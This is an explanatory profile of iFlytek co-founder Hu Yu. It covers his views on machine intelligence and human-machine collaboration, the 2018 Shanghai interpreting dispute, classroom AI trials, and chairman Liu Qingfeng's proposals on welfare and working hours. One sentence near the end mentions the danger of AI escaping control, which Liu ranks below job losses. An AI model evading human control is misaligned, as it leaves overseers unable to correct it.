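# Hu Yu on AI, education and how people and machines should work together

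## Who is Hu Yu, and where are his views recorded?

Hu Yu (胡郁) is a Chinese speech scientist, entrepreneur and investor who co-founded iFlytek (科大讯飞), which began in speech technology and now sells AI products to schools, courts, health services and the general public. He was one of its senior managers until 2021 and has since chaired a company that designs AI chips. Over the years he has made a small number of public remarks about what machines can and cannot do, how people should work alongside them, and how teaching might change. Most survive because a reporter wrote them up for the trade press, a business partner's magazine or a local news site, so it helps to know who wrote each account and what business Hu was in at the time.

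### From speech research to chips

Hu studied at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, where he earned a doctorate in signal processing and is also an adjunct professor, according to *Dr. Yu HU, PhD*, a profile on the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology website. iFlytek also grew out of USTC, as Hu remarked in China Daily's *Quotable* (2017). The founders' first aim, in 1999, was to make machines talk. Hu later told Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer and a partner of iFlytek, "We had no idea at the time that we were working on AI". He added that they might never have started if they had known how hard the business would be. Around 2004, his team came to think they were holding a key piece of AI.

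Hu's scientific record is in speech technology. HKUST credits teams under Hu with five consecutive first places in a speaker-recognition contest (identifying who is talking) run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and with fourteen in a row in the Blizzard competition for synthetic speech. It also counts over 70 papers and 200 patent filings. *AI expert shares insights with UIC students and staff* (Wang, 2021), about a lecture Hu gave that year at UIC, a university in Zhuhai, lists two further titles: chief expert of a key project in the national high-tech research programme, and executive director of the national engineering laboratory for speech and language. The HKUST text is promotional and its counts may well come from Hu's own office, but nobody disputes the general picture. The record shows no sign of research on schooling or social policy, subjects on which Hu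 speaks as an engineer and businessman.

By 2016 Hu was a senior executive at iFlytek, though English-language reports gave him different titles. TechNode (2016), a site that covers Chinese technology, called him president in September. Seven weeks later the China Daily reporter Liu (2016) called him a vice president in *Tech savvies' views on China's AI 'fever'*. From 2017 English-language sources usually call him executive president, and by the time of the Huawei interview he also headed the consumer business group.

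Hu left the listed company in 2021, according to *AI technology innovation* (2021), a blog's English version of an interview with him. The phrase "listed company" leaves open whether he kept shares or other ties. He went to Lingsi (聆思科技), a chip company that came out of iFlytek's business group for connected devices in 2020. Hu is its chairman, and Wang Zhiguo, a former iFlytek vice president, is its chief executive. The latest dated evidence that Hu is chairman is ITBear's *讯飞系造芯，合肥国资近5亿重仓*, a trade-press article of 10 July 2026 on Lingsi's new funding.

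Hu's other current roles are less certain. An undated HKUST profile lists him as an adjunct professor at the university's Guangzhou campus, chairman or founding partner of a dozen consumer technology companies, and an investor in more than 40. It describes his iFlytek presidency in the past tense, so it was probably written after he left, but it doesn't show whether he still held the Guangzhou post in late 2026.

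### What iFlytek makes and sells to schools

iFlytek's older products turn speech into text, text into speech, and one language into another. On top of these it now has its own large model (大模型, the usual Chinese term for a large AI model trained on broad data, such as the one behind a chatbot), which it calls Spark. Revenue in 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan, up 16 percent, according to DoNews' *科大讯飞*, a running list of news items about the company. Outside developers can build on its technology through an open platform, which had some 180,000 of them in September 2016 and more than 10 million by January 2026.

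Education is one of the company's oldest markets, and iFLYTEK (2026) says it has worked in it for 21 years. Its range of offerings for schools was already broad while Hu was there. In August 2019 the company's education research institute (讯飞教育技术研究院) divided the uses of AI in schools into teaching, learning, examinations and assessment, management, and miscellaneous others in its "blue book" on intelligent education, *智能教育发展蓝皮书（简版）* (2019). The company also sells learning tablets to families. The T90 series, released in February 2026, sets work according to the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks a pupil can manage with help but not yet alone. iFLYTEK (2026) also promotes a version of Spark made for education, which it took to the World Digital Education Conference in Hangzhou in May 2026.

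Universities are both customers and research partners of iFlytek. A centre under China's Ministry of Education runs a fund jointly with the company. The call for the fund's third round, 教育部高等学校科学研究发展中心's *中国高校产学研创新基金―科大讯飞高校创新研究专项（三期）申请指南说明* (2025), sets support for each successful project at 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, partly in cash and partly in software and equipment. One of the topics is building a model for a single academic discipline on top of Spark, for use in teaching, study, administration and research.

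Exam marking is the school use for which there are figures from Hu's time. Huawei reported that two AI systems marked a set of college entrance papers in a trial in Jiangsu province. On the Chinese essays, their scores differed by less than seven points a paper on average, and they were 92.82 percent consistent, over 5 percent better than two human teachers usually manage. This result is weaker than it sounds because agreement measures only consistency, and two systems that learned from similar data can agree on the same wrong mark. A partner's magazine also published the consistency figure without saying how many papers there were or what counted as consistent.

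### Perceptual and cognitive intelligence

Hu describes the company's progress as a move from perceptual intelligence (感知智能), the ability of machines to recognise speech, images and other signals, to cognitive intelligence (认知智能), the ability to understand language, reason and use knowledge. A dictation program needs only perceptual intelligence to turn a lecture into text, but it would need cognitive intelligence to answer a question about the lecture.

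The two terms come from a scheme that had three stages when Hu presented it at a meetup in Shanghai around the end of August 2016. The lowest was computational intelligence, where Hu thought machines had already overtaken people. His example was AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten the Korean master Lee Se-dol that year. He also thought machines were ahead in the second stage, which TechNode translated as "sensory" intelligence, because computers can detect the world by radar, ultrasound and laser and people can't. The third was cognition, which Hu saw as what sets humans apart from animals. "No machine can do that now," he said. He added that every existing system was specialized for something like board games or companionship, and that none was general.

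Hu argued to Huawei that human superiority rests on mastery of language, because people use language to express knowledge and then use that knowledge to reason and make decisions. This theory suited iFlytek as a speech company, and it also served as a research plan. In 2014 iFlytek launched the Super Brain, a project led by Hu that aimed to move machines from perception to cognition. By 2016 it had components for seeing, reading and listening, and others for forming concepts, making decisions and expressing the result.

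Seven years later, in Guiyang, Hu said that iFlytek had gone from perceptual to cognitive intelligence and was applying it in education, city management and health care. 王 (2023) reported this in *孔学堂文明论坛|专访科大讯飞联合创始人胡郁,谈阳明心学、人工智能等* for the local news site Guiyang Net. The Chinese verb, 迈向, means to stride towards something, so Hu may have meant that iFlytek was moving towards cognitive intelligence, not that it had reached it. He gave no test for telling which, so "cognitive" is partly a technical term and partly a marketing label for the company's next products.

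Hu's 2016 verdict described the machines of that year and should not be applied to today's. 李 (2026) reported in *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前* that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 pieces of mathematical research generated by one of its internal models, some of it on problems that had been open for decades.

### The public record

Seven items make up the dated record of Hu speaking on AI, and they are uneven.

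| When Hu spoke | Occasion | Who published it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of August 2016 | Technology meetup, Shanghai | TechNode, 6 September 2016 | English report with long quotations |
| October 2016 | Comments on China's AI industry | Liu, for China Daily, 24 October 2016 | Short English report |
| October 2017 | iFlytek's announcement of a fund for developers | China Daily, 27 October 2017 | One quotation in English |
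| Probably second half of 2018 | Magazine interview | Huawei, undated | English article with quotations |
| 29 September 2021 | Lecture at UIC, Zhuhai | Wang, for the university, 19 October 2021 | Notice of the event |
| 2021 | Interview on AI innovation | *AI technology innovation*, 11 October 2021 | Questions and answers in English translation |
| 10 November 2023 | Interview before a forum in Guiyang | 王, for Guiyang Net; Huanqiu reposted it | Chinese report with quotations |

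None of these is a full transcript in Chinese. The Guiyang report comes closest to Hu's own wording because it quotes him in Chinese, but the reporter chose the quotations and paraphrased what he said between them.

The Huawei article appears to date from the second half of 2018, judging by its contents. The latest events it mentions are the release of iFlytek's second translation device in April 2018 and an agreement between the two companies that May. It also lists thirteen straight wins for iFlytek at Blizzard, a yearly contest, while the later HKUST profile lists fourteen. The article is the fullest statement of Hu's ideas about intelligence, and also the friendliest, ending with praise for the partnership between the two firms. The magazine, not Hu, makes several of the claims, including those about the exam trial, so it would be a mistake to quote them as his opinions.

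The 2021 interview is laid out as a transcript, but its English is stiff, and without the Chinese to compare it with, the exact wording is not reliable enough to base an argument on. The general meaning is probably reliable. Hu thought that publicity for pure concepts had faded since 2016 and 2017, and that people in the field now cared more about turning AI into an industry, through either hardware or services.

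The Zhuhai lecture covered the origin of AI, current research and its prospects, but no record survives of what Hu said about them. Students asked questions afterwards, but the university's notice doesn't include the questions or the answers. The lecture is therefore evidence only that Hu talks to students about AI.

The record from Guiyang has a similar gap, because it does not include what Hu told the forum itself. The forum, on the Ming philosopher Wang Yangming and the spirit of entrepreneurship, opened on the morning of 11 November 2023. Hu's recorded remarks, about Wang Yangming's philosophy, research, culture and the training of young people, come from an interview he gave the evening before. A website called Adminso carries a machine-translated English copy of the interview dated July 2024, which could be mistaken for a newer statement. The translation is also unreliable in detail.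 For example, it renders Hu's term "expert system" (专家系统), which is long established in AI, as "knowledge base system".

The latest known record of Hu's views dates from November 2023. No speech or interview from 2024, 2025 or 2026 has been found, and the July 2026 article on Lingsi mentions Hu without quoting him. All of his known statements about AI therefore predate the systems now in use.

It is easy to fill the gap in Hu's record with the words of Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman, who speaks often and at length about AI and society. Liu discussed "human-machine coupling" (人机耦合), in which a person and a system continually correct and prompt each other, at Shanghai International Studies University in November 2018. In October 2026 he told 李 that social security must adapt to AI, and suggested a three-day working week. Hu co-founded the company with Liu and may agree with some of this,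 but there is no record of Hu saying so.

### Commercial interests

Hu has a financial or professional stake in several of the things he talks about. Lingsi designs chips that run AI inside a device, without sending data to a remote server. By July 2026 it had shipped more than 150 million chips, and its customers included the appliance makers Haier and Midea and the large education company New Oriental. It is doing early joint research with manufacturers on robots, personal computers, cars and smart homes. According to HKUST, Hu's other investments include makers of AI processors, toy robots, service robots and portable power supplies. His portfolio would benefit if children learned and played with AI devices.

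Hu also kept financial backing from iFlytek after he left. Liu Qingfeng put more than 100 million yuan into Lingsi in 2021. In 2026, iFlytek's venture arm joined a round of nearly 500 million yuan led by state investment companies from Anhui province and its capital, Hefei. The published accounts don't include the size of Hu's stake in Lingsi or whether he still holds iFlytek shares.

The Huawei interview shows this interest. Hu, then head of iFlytek's consumer business, gave sensible design reasons for a traveller to buy a separate translation device when a phone can translate, but he was also making a sales pitch. He said that people hold phones close to the face, phones pick up background noise, an app takes more than one click, and pushing a phone at a stranger is rude.

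A second, less clear case is Hu's expectation, in the same article, that all AI applications would run on the cloud, with computing on the device in a supporting role. Huawei sells cloud services. Lingsi's 2026 pitch to investors starts from the drawbacks of the cloud: delay, cost, lost connections and privacy. The difference may only reflect a change in the technology, since hardly anyone in 2018 was planning to run a large model on a household appliance. The 2026 pitch is also the company's, not a statement by Hu. Still, when he recommends a particular kind of machine, it is worth checking the date and who was selling it.

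## What does Hu Yu say about people and machines working together?

Hu has said very little about how people should work with machines, though he has said a good deal about what machines can do. Chinese discussions use two terms for this kind of work. Human-machine collaboration (人机协同) is any arrangement in which a person and an AI system each do part of one task. Human-machine coupling (人机耦合) is a closer form, in which the two keep correcting and prompting each other. Hu's colleagues at iFlytek were using the term "coupling" in public by 2018, but Hu is not known to have used either term. He may have done so, since few Chinese press reports of his talks have been found. His view of how people and machines should work together therefore has to be inferred mostly from his remarks about what machines can do.

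### What Hu leaves to people

At the Shanghai meetup in 2016, Hu assigned calculation and sensing to machines and cognition to people. "AI is out of the question without understanding of human language," he said, and he counted the concepts behind the words and the relations between them as part of that understanding. TechNode's reporter took him to mean that AI was still far from comparable to human intelligence. About two years later, Huawei began its interview by attributing to Hu the view that AI was starting to approach human intelligence.

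Both statements are paraphrases, so the apparent change of mind may not be real. Where Huawei quotes him directly, Hu still calls cognitive intelligence the biggest difference between people and machines. The more hopeful opening may partly reflect progress in speech recognition. The magazine put iFlytek's accuracy at 60.2 percent six years earlier and at over 98 percent by then.

Hu's remarks suggest that machines should do the calculating and perceiving, while people keep the work that needs language, reasoning and complex decisions. His point that each machine has a single speciality also implies that somebody has to choose the machine and decide what to do with its output, though he didn't draw that conclusion himself. He didn't say who should check the machine's work.

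Huawei's examples from courts and classrooms don't settle it either, and the magazine doesn't attribute them to Hu Yu. In a pilot study, trials were 30 percent shorter when speech recognition replaced a human court reporter. The article reports neither the number of errors in the record nor any check by a person, though one wrong word in a witness's testimony could matter a great deal. In the Jiangsu exam trial, the magazine compared two AI markers with each other. An exam board could sensibly have a teacher review the scripts on which the two disagree, but the article describes no such step.

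Hu seems to treat this division of work as temporary, since his Super Brain project aimed to extend machines into the work he had left to people. If people do only what machines can't yet do, their share shrinks as machines improve. One could argue instead that people should keep certain decisions even where a machine decides better, for example because somebody has to answer for a verdict or a grade. Hu doesn't make this argument in any known interview.

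Hu's one concrete proposal for large models appears in Adminso's *Kong Xuetang Civilization Forum* (2023), the machine-translated copy of his Guiyang interview. He suggested turning Wang Yangming's teachings and the stories around them into an expert system and spreading it abroad in many languages. People would supply the content, and the machine would presumably arrange and translate it. Again, he didn't say whether a scholar would check the result.

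### Learning from users

Hu comes closest to the idea of coupling when he talks about data. According to Huawei, the Super Brain updated itself with data from real use. Hu compared this to a ripple. He said that as a product reaches more people, the volume of data grows exponentially and his team can improve the product faster. iFlytek's voice platform was already handling nearly 4.6 billion interactions a day.

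This is at most half of coupling. Users help improve the machine, perhaps without knowing it, and benefit later, when it is updated. Hu doesn't discuss a person who deliberately teaches the system, or how the system's output might change what that person does next. Data from use is also less helpful for improving the system than corrections are. If a user gives up on a bad transcript, the company may have the recording but not the correct words.

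Six years later, researchers at Tsinghua University still regarded learning from users as an unsolved problem. In *人机协同中的交互式学习* ("Interactive learning in human-machine collaboration"), 喻纯, 王重阳, 陈伟浩 and colleagues (2024) compared a large model to an apprentice. The apprentice first reads a great many books, just as the model is trained on huge collections of text. It then asks a teacher, which corresponds to reinforcement learning from human feedback: people judge the model's answers, and developers train it on those judgements. At work, the apprentice finds that customers need things that neither the books nor the teacher covered. The researchers wrote that machines lacked an effective way to pick up such specialist or personal knowledge on the job, and proposed that machines learn it through ordinary interaction with users. They had some reason to stress this gap because they were promoting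 their own line of research, but if they were right, more data of the kind Hu described had not closed it.

### A transcript as an illustration

Transcription illustrates how such an arrangement works. iFlytek sells it to consumers through its SR series of voice recorders, which launched in May 2019 and turn speech into text as people talk, according to *讯飞智能录音笔*, a Peking University business case by 孟涓涓, 翁翕, 雷莹 and colleagues (2022). The illustration below is not Hu's, and its figures are assumptions, except for the accuracy rates of 60.2 and 98 percent, which are Huawei's.

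Suppose a one-hour lecture comes to 15,000 Chinese characters. A typist who averages 60 characters a minute, including pauses, needs 250 minutes to transcribe it. Someone correcting a machine draft listens to the recording once, which takes 60 minutes, and spends ten seconds on each error. If *a* is the share of characters in the draft that are correct, the work takes 60 + 2,500 × (1 − *a*) minutes.

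| Accuracy of the draft | Errors | Minutes to correct it | Minutes to type from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.2% | 5,970 | 1,055 | 250 |
| 92.4% | 1,140 | 250 | 250 |
| 98% | 300 | 110 | 250 |
| 99.9% | 15 | 62.5 | 250 |

At the lowest accuracy, correcting the draft takes longer than typing from scratch. The two methods take the same time at about 92 percent accuracy. At 98 percent, correcting the draft saves the person more than half the time, and 50 of the remaining 110 minutes go on corrections. Better software can save most of that correction time, but the person still has to spend an hour listening.

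Reading the draft without listening to the recording saves more time, but it lets errors through. A reader will notice nonsense but not a wrong word that makes sense, and Chinese has many words that sound alike. For example, a *qīzhōng* exam can be a mid-term exam (期中) or an end-of-term exam (期终). Even the recording won't show which one the lecturer meant, so the person checking has to know something about the course.

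Corrections can improve the system in two ways. The corrector can add the lecturer's name and technical terms to a list of expected words, which helps with the next lecture. The company can also collect recordings with their corrected texts and train the next version on them. But if the corrector catches 90 percent of 300 errors, the other 30 go back into the system marked as correct. To learn from its users, the company would need a second person to check at least a sample of the corrected texts.

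### The conference in Shanghai

In September 2018 Hu had to comment on a real case of this kind. At an innovation forum in Shanghai on 20 September, one screen showed a transcript of a Japanese professor's English speech and another showed a Chinese translation, both with iFlytek's branding. Bell Wang, one of the interpreters, wrote online that the Chinese text was a transcript of what he and a colleague had said in their booth. His evidence, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Company Accused of Using Humans to Fake Its AI*, was that the English screen showed "Devil's Forum" instead of "Davos Forum", while the Chinese screen had the name right, as his colleague did. Slator, a translation-industry news site, reported that the live broadcast replaced the interpreters' voices with a synthetic voice reading their words.

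Hu answered on the social network Weibo. According to Sixth Tone, he said the tool at the conference was for transcribing, not translating. A fuller denial in Caixin Global's *iFlytek Accused of Giving Its AI Program Credit for Translations* (2018) comes from an unnamed chief executive who posted a day later. That may have been Hu, but Liu Qingfeng also used the title, so it isn't safe to credit the quotation to either.

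Hu's distinction is correct, because software that transcribes an interpreter's Chinese is doing speech recognition, and the interpreter has done the translating. But it doesn't resolve Wang's complaint, which was about credit. An audience that reads a label explaining the software still doesn't know whose translation it is reading. The company, though not Hu, defended the arrangement as "human-machine coupling", according to TechNode's *iFlytek Accused of Giving Its AI Program Credit for Translations* (2018). The phrase fits poorly because the machine didn't help the interpreters, and they had no say in what it did with their words.

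iFlytek denied faking its technology, and the South China Morning Post's *National AI champion iFlytek in dispute over ‘automated’ speech translation* reports that the organisers backed its account, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company did. Wang later conceded that his post was too emotional and that iFlytek had often admitted that machines couldn't replace interpreters. According to Slator, he also wrote that the company had promised to look into crediting interpreters and asking their permission. He suggested showing the interpreter's name and photograph on the screen, which would have cost almost nothing and kept the audience from mistaking the interpreters' skill for the machine's.

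### Hu's ideas and the common language

People around Hu used the term "coupling". In November 2018, Liu Qingfeng said it had two sides, machines assisting people (机器辅助人工) and people helping machines (人工帮助机器), according to MBAChina. At the same university event, Wang Wei, a vice president in iFlytek's consumer group, also praised human-machine coupling, according to Shanghai International Studies University. Hu headed that group, so he must have known the term.

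In an April 2019 interview reported by the state broadcaster CGTN, Liu called for "human-centered" collaboration between people and machines (Cai, 2019, *iFLYTEK CEO*). Liu thought AI could take over repetitive jobs but could hardly change its own programming without human help, and saw collaboration partly as a way to reach general AI. In August, Du Lan, a senior vice president of iFlytek, told a reporter that machines would do simple, repetitive tasks while people worked with them on more creative ones. Du said AI could do only well-defined jobs "with boundaries", and that its human partners would do the jobs that lacked such boundaries (Chu, 2019, *Job prospects in the age of AI may be less severe*).

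By 2023 the government was using the same vocabulary. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told a Beijing conference on 9 June that collaboration between people and machines would speed up. CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated a Chinese news report on the speech as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu expected a mixed division of labour to affect content production and other intellectual work. His view was less comforting than the iFlytek executives', because the Chinese verb, 冲击, suggests a blow and is harsher than the English "impact".

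Hu's remark that each machine has one speciality is close to Du's point about boundaries. His emphasis on language is more distinctive and leads to a different division of work. Filling in a standard contract takes a lot of language but has clear limits, so Hu's scheme would leave it to a person, while Du's would give it to a machine. Large models now draft such contracts, so Du's division fits current practice better in this case.

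### Does the pair do better than either alone?

Showing that collaboration works requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. It isn't enough for the pair to beat the unaided person, because the machine might have done even better alone.

The best figures from iFlytek's own field don't include results for a machine working alone. Its joint laboratory with Shanghai International Studies University built an app to help interpreters, over 54 rounds of user research, testing and improvement. The share of information that interpreters conveyed rose from 88 to 97 percent, and their workload pressure fell by 20 percent. If those numbers are right, the app removed three quarters of the omissions, a large gain. But they come from the partners that made the app, without the number of interpreters or an explanation of how pressure was measured. They support the claim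 that a machine can help an interpreter, but they aren't evidence that the interpreter still improves on the machine.

That question gets harder as the machine improves. In a speech quoted in Cyberport's *Listed AI Company iFLYTEK and Subsidiary Xunfei Healthcare to Establish International Headquarters* (2024), Liu said that iFlytek's transcription had outperformed human stenographers. If this is true, a corrector could make the transcript of the one-hour lecture worse. A corrector who fixes 270 of 300 errors but wrongly changes 20 correct characters leaves 50 errors, a clear improvement. But if the draft has only 15 errors, and the corrector fixes 13 and again makes 20 wrong changes, the transcript ends up with 22. A person may still be useful for catching the one error that would do real harm, but general proofreading is no longer worthwhile.

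Medicine has the same problem with checking, and a wrong record there can hurt someone. iFLYTEK (2026) reports that doctors accept 91 percent of the medical records its AI writes. The figure dates from well after Hu left. It could mean the records are good, or that busy doctors sign them without checking. A hospital could find out which by planting errors in some test drafts and counting how many the doctors catch.

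## How does Hu Yu think education and society should adapt?

Hu's known ideas about education and society come almost entirely from the Guiyang interview of November 2023. He wanted the city to use more data in teaching and people of several ages to study Wang Yangming. He also hoped AI could spread Wang's thought abroad. He has made no known statement about welfare, working hours or new laws.

Much of this reflects the occasion. Guiyang Net had asked Hu how the city could make more of its connection with Wang, who had his great insight at nearby Longchang. A park there now draws tourists to the cave associated with it. Hu was in town for a forum whose organisers included the city's publicity department and its bureau of culture and tourism, according to China Daily (2023). His remarks on education were part of his answer to Guiyang Net. They are a guest's suggestions to a host, so they shouldn't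 be read as a worked-out education policy.

### Unity of knowledge and action

Unity of knowledge and action (知行合一) is Wang's teaching that knowing and doing are inseparable. It is mainly about moral knowledge. For Wang, people who can explain why children should care for their parents but neglect their own don't yet know what filial duty is. The philosopher Guo Qiyong (2018) explains in *王阳明的生命关怀与生态智慧* that once people fully understand, they act as a matter of course. Selfish desire gets in the way by cutting people off from a moral sense they already have.

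Hu told 王, a Guiyang Net reporter, that the idea was a very important part of iFlytek's business philosophy. He said things are often easy to know and hard to do, so they need checking again and again. He divided the company's 24 years into a research path and a commercial path, and saw the idea applied in both. In research, his team spent years moving from machines that talk to machines that recognize what people say. The team put more into the field after learning what academic researchers were doing, and in 2010, by Hu's account, it led the way in solving speech recognition. On the commercial path, the company sold its technology to partners, built it into devices and produced smart earphones. Hu called summing up past experience "knowing", and using the technology in more and more fields "doing".

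This is closer to how engineers work than to what Wang taught. "Easy to know, hard to do" is an old Chinese idea, and it assumes the gap between knowing and doing that Wang denied. Wang complained of people who put off acting until they had finished learning, and so never managed either. In Hu's version, knowing and doing alternate, as the company learns something, applies it and learns from the result. His usage can still be reasonably defended, because an engineer with a theory of speech recognition doesn't really know that it works until a machine recognises speech. Hu makes much the same point when he insists on repeated checking.

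The bigger difference is in the kind of knowledge each has in mind. Hu's examples are all about knowing how to build and sell something, so a company could follow his version perfectly and still sell schools a product that teaches nothing. Wang's standard is stricter. If managers say they know that a learning tablet does children no good but keep selling it, then by his standard they don't know it.

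Other guests drew moral lessons for business, as 董容语, 舒锐 and 黎荣 (2023) reported in *守文化之正 创时代之新* for the Guiyang Daily. The economist Huang Jianhui said that a firm whose staff all acted from conscience wouldn't make shoddy or fake goods. Zhou Beichen, who chairs a capital management company, wanted entrepreneurs to use the wealth they made for the public good. Hu may well agree with both, but in his recorded remarks he draws on Wang to discuss persistence and method.

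### The proposals from Guiyang

Hu made his education proposal in a single sentence. He said that because Guiyang has a strong big-data industry, it could make full use of big-data technology in language teaching and all-round education (素质教育) when training a new generation, with the study of Yangming culture included throughout. 素质教育 is the usual Chinese term for schooling that aims to develop character, health and creativity as well as exam results. The proposal covered middle-aged people as well as teenagers and young adults, and it is Hu's only known remark about adult learning.

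He didn't say which data he meant, who would collect it or what a teacher would do with it. The 2019 blue book from iFlytek's education research institute may give an idea. In the systems it covers, software records how pupils do before, during and after class, builds a profile of each one and recommends material to match. In language teaching, for example, many people in southwestern China don't distinguish *n* from *l* at the start of a syllable, so software could detect when a pupil mixes them up and assign extra practice.

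It is much harder to picture for lessons on Wang Yangming. Software can check whether a pupil remembers a story about Wang or can explain a passage, but by Wang's own standard, the pupil has learned the lesson only by acting on it. To measure that, a school would have to collect data on how children behave at home and with their friends. This raises, almost at once, the question of what a school should leave unrecorded, which Hu didn't discuss.

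Many guests at the forum wanted Wang to be taught more widely. Li Chenggui, a philosophy professor at Nanjing University, told the Guiyang Daily that Yangming thought should enter textbooks and classrooms at every stage from kindergarten to the doctorate. Hu added the use of technology, which suited his background and a city that had attracted more than 500 companies to a new big-data district. Like other guests, he also suggested using Guiyang's scenery and Yangming heritage together to improve tourism.

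Hu's plan for reaching foreign audiences, a multilingual expert system on Wang's teachings, is more concrete, since somebody could start building it. He proposed it just after saying that large models had brought a major change to AI, but it isn't clear whether he wanted it to use one. The choice matters because a traditional expert system applies facts and rules written by specialists, so scholars can trace any answer to its source. A large model can converse in dozens of languages, but it can also make up a convincing saying and attribute it to Wang.

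The two can work together. Scholars could assemble Wang's writings and recorded conversations, software could find the passages that bear on a question, and a large model could explain them in the reader's language alongside the original text. Someone would still have to decide how to translate the main terms. English translators have rendered Wang's *liangzhi* (良知) as "innate knowledge", "pure knowing" and "conscience", and a reader who sees only "conscience" may mistake Wang for a much more familiar kind of moralist. Hu claimed only that such a system would presumably do something to promote cultural exchange.

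Hu also said it was very important to combine the scientist and the entrepreneur during a new round of change in how people live and produce things. The Chinese wording could mean one person in both roles or two groups working closely together. 王 introduced the remark by praising Hu as both, which favours the first reading. Hu added that research and industry mattered less than whether people could keep their minds on the questions they cared about, bring different views together, and think while they acted.

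This general hope is the nearest he comes to advice on how adults should prepare for AI. It is aimed at people who are leading the change, and a court stenographer or translator whose work is disappearing would find little to use in it. In fairness, Hu was speaking before a forum on entrepreneurship and is not known to have been asked about such workers.

### Children, teachers and the law

Hu has named no subjects besides language and Yangming culture that children should study more or less because of AI. He isn't on record about whether pupils should use chatbots for homework, what teachers should stop doing, or how schools should examine pupils who have AI at home. In the 2021 interview published as *AI technology innovation*, he remarked that people in the field were increasingly discussing how AI affects life and business, but the remark only described that debate.

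The company he helped to run said more. According to the blue book, published two years before Hu left, schools should move from standardised teaching, which suited an industrial age, to personal and varied teaching that produces inventive people. Teachers' roles would change as they learned to work with intelligent tools, but machines would not replace them. The institute thought schools could achieve both good teaching and efficiency only if people and machines worked together. It also called for technical standards, an ethical framework for "trustworthy" AI, a system for supervising AI safety, and laws to keep AI in education healthy.

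Some of this goes further than anything Hu is known to have said. A senior manager is unlikely to have objected to it, but a company report is weak evidence of what one manager thinks. The report is also partly marketing, since a promise that no teacher will lose a job makes the products easier to sell to schools, where teachers have to use them.

### Does AI teaching work?

iFlytek's technology is certainly widespread in schools, if its figures are right. More than 60,000 primary and secondary schools use its products, about one in three, according to 凤凰网's *从“会答”到“会教”，一家AI公司的教育底气从哪来？* (2026). The article appeared as the school year began and follows a mother shopping for a learning tablet, in a tone that is friendly to the company. 财经网's *AI落地三道难题，科大讯飞在乌镇现场作答* (2026) has figures for Zhejiang province: over 5,000 schools and more than four million teachers and students. It also credits iFlytek's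 marking machines with saving teachers over 14 million hours in total, and says that the newest can mark a class's homework in as little as five minutes. The site labels the text as company publicity. In rural Anhui, iFLYTEK (2026) says, its teaching systems have begun to reach schools in several mountainous counties.

These are all the company's own claims, and they measure reach. The Zhejiang figures work out to about 800 people per school, which is close to the size of a whole school, so the total may include everyone at a school that has bought a product, whether or not they use it. The marking figure depends on how long the company assumes a teacher would have taken. If it is accurate, the time saved is a real benefit to tired teachers. Whether pupils gain depends on what teachers do with that time and on what they miss by no longer reading the homework themselves.

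To find out whether pupils learn more with AI, researchers have to compare similar groups with and without it, then test everyone without it. Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They randomly assigned classes to three ways of practising maths. One group had only its notes and textbooks, another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

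| Group | Practice score, compared with notes and textbooks only | Exam score without AI, compared with notes and textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 percent higher | About the same |

Both AI tools improved practice scores, but the ordinary chatbot left pupils worse off in the exam, probably because it did the work that would have taught them something. The hints prevented this harm, though pupils who had them learned no more than those with a textbook. A school that judged either tool by homework would have greatly overestimated how much it helped pupils learn.

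A trial at Harvard had a better result. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues had half of a group of 194 physics students study a topic in an interactive class while the other half studied it at home with an AI tutor, then swapped the halves for a second topic. On tests straight after each lesson, the median student gained more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time. The researchers put the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for education. But the students were unusually able, the course staff had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to follow, and the tests didn't measure how much students remembered a month later.

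Both experiments used models from 2023, so today's tutors should make fewer mistakes. But a more accurate chatbot doesn't obviously solve the problem in Turkey, because it is even better at doing a pupil's homework. The two trials support a qualified version of Hu's hope, that technology can improve teaching when teachers design it carefully around what the pupil has to do. They don't support the idea that adding data or AI to lessons is enough. Neither tested an iFlytek product, but the company is well placed to run such a trial. It could give a product to a random half of the schools that order it, make the rest wait a term, and compare exam results.

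### Liu Qingfeng's advice to students

iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, has definite views on most of the questions that Hu leaves open. Hu has taken no known position on Liu's views.

In September 2026 Liu visited Tsinghua and Peking universities to recruit graduates. The reporter 张俊达 (2026) published an edited version of his exchanges with students in *刘庆峰对话清北学子*. Liu told students to get a solid grounding in maths, science and basic programming first, and then to make full use of AI tools. In his view, the main thing was being able to tell whether the AI's output was right. He thought large models could do 95 to 99 percent of the basic work in a job, but experts needed to check the critical last part, particularly in fields such as medicine, energy and spaceflight.

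Liu gave arts students different advice. He said they needn't become technical experts, because large models could make up for weak engineering skills, and ideas, taste and judgement would count for more. He especially wanted them in iFlytek's education business, to study which abilities people will need. He advised everyone to broaden their horizons and do work they loved.

Liu was recruiting, so he had reason to be encouraging. But his advice about foundations is sensible, and the Turkish experiment gives some support for the order he put things in. Someone who has always let AI do the basic work may never learn enough to check it. This is a problem for employers too, including iFlytek, because beginners have usually learned to judge good work by doing the routine tasks that AI now does.

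### Liu on welfare and work

Liu's proposals for society are more radical. On 22 October 2026 he told 李 that society first needed a safety net, which had been his leading proposal at that year's national legislative session. He also asked whether the working week could fall from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four, so that more people could keep a job and a sense of worth. He wanted society to define new kinds of work quickly, and people might one day earn a wage for exercising every day or singing well.

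This rests on Liu's estimate that within perhaps five years, and ten at most, 10 to 20 percent of people could produce all the goods that society now needs. He considered this prospect more urgent than the danger of AI becoming self-aware or escaping control. He gave no calculation, and factories, hospitals and farms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, even one that works. For these reasons, and because Liu sells automation, his estimate should be treated as an informed guess.

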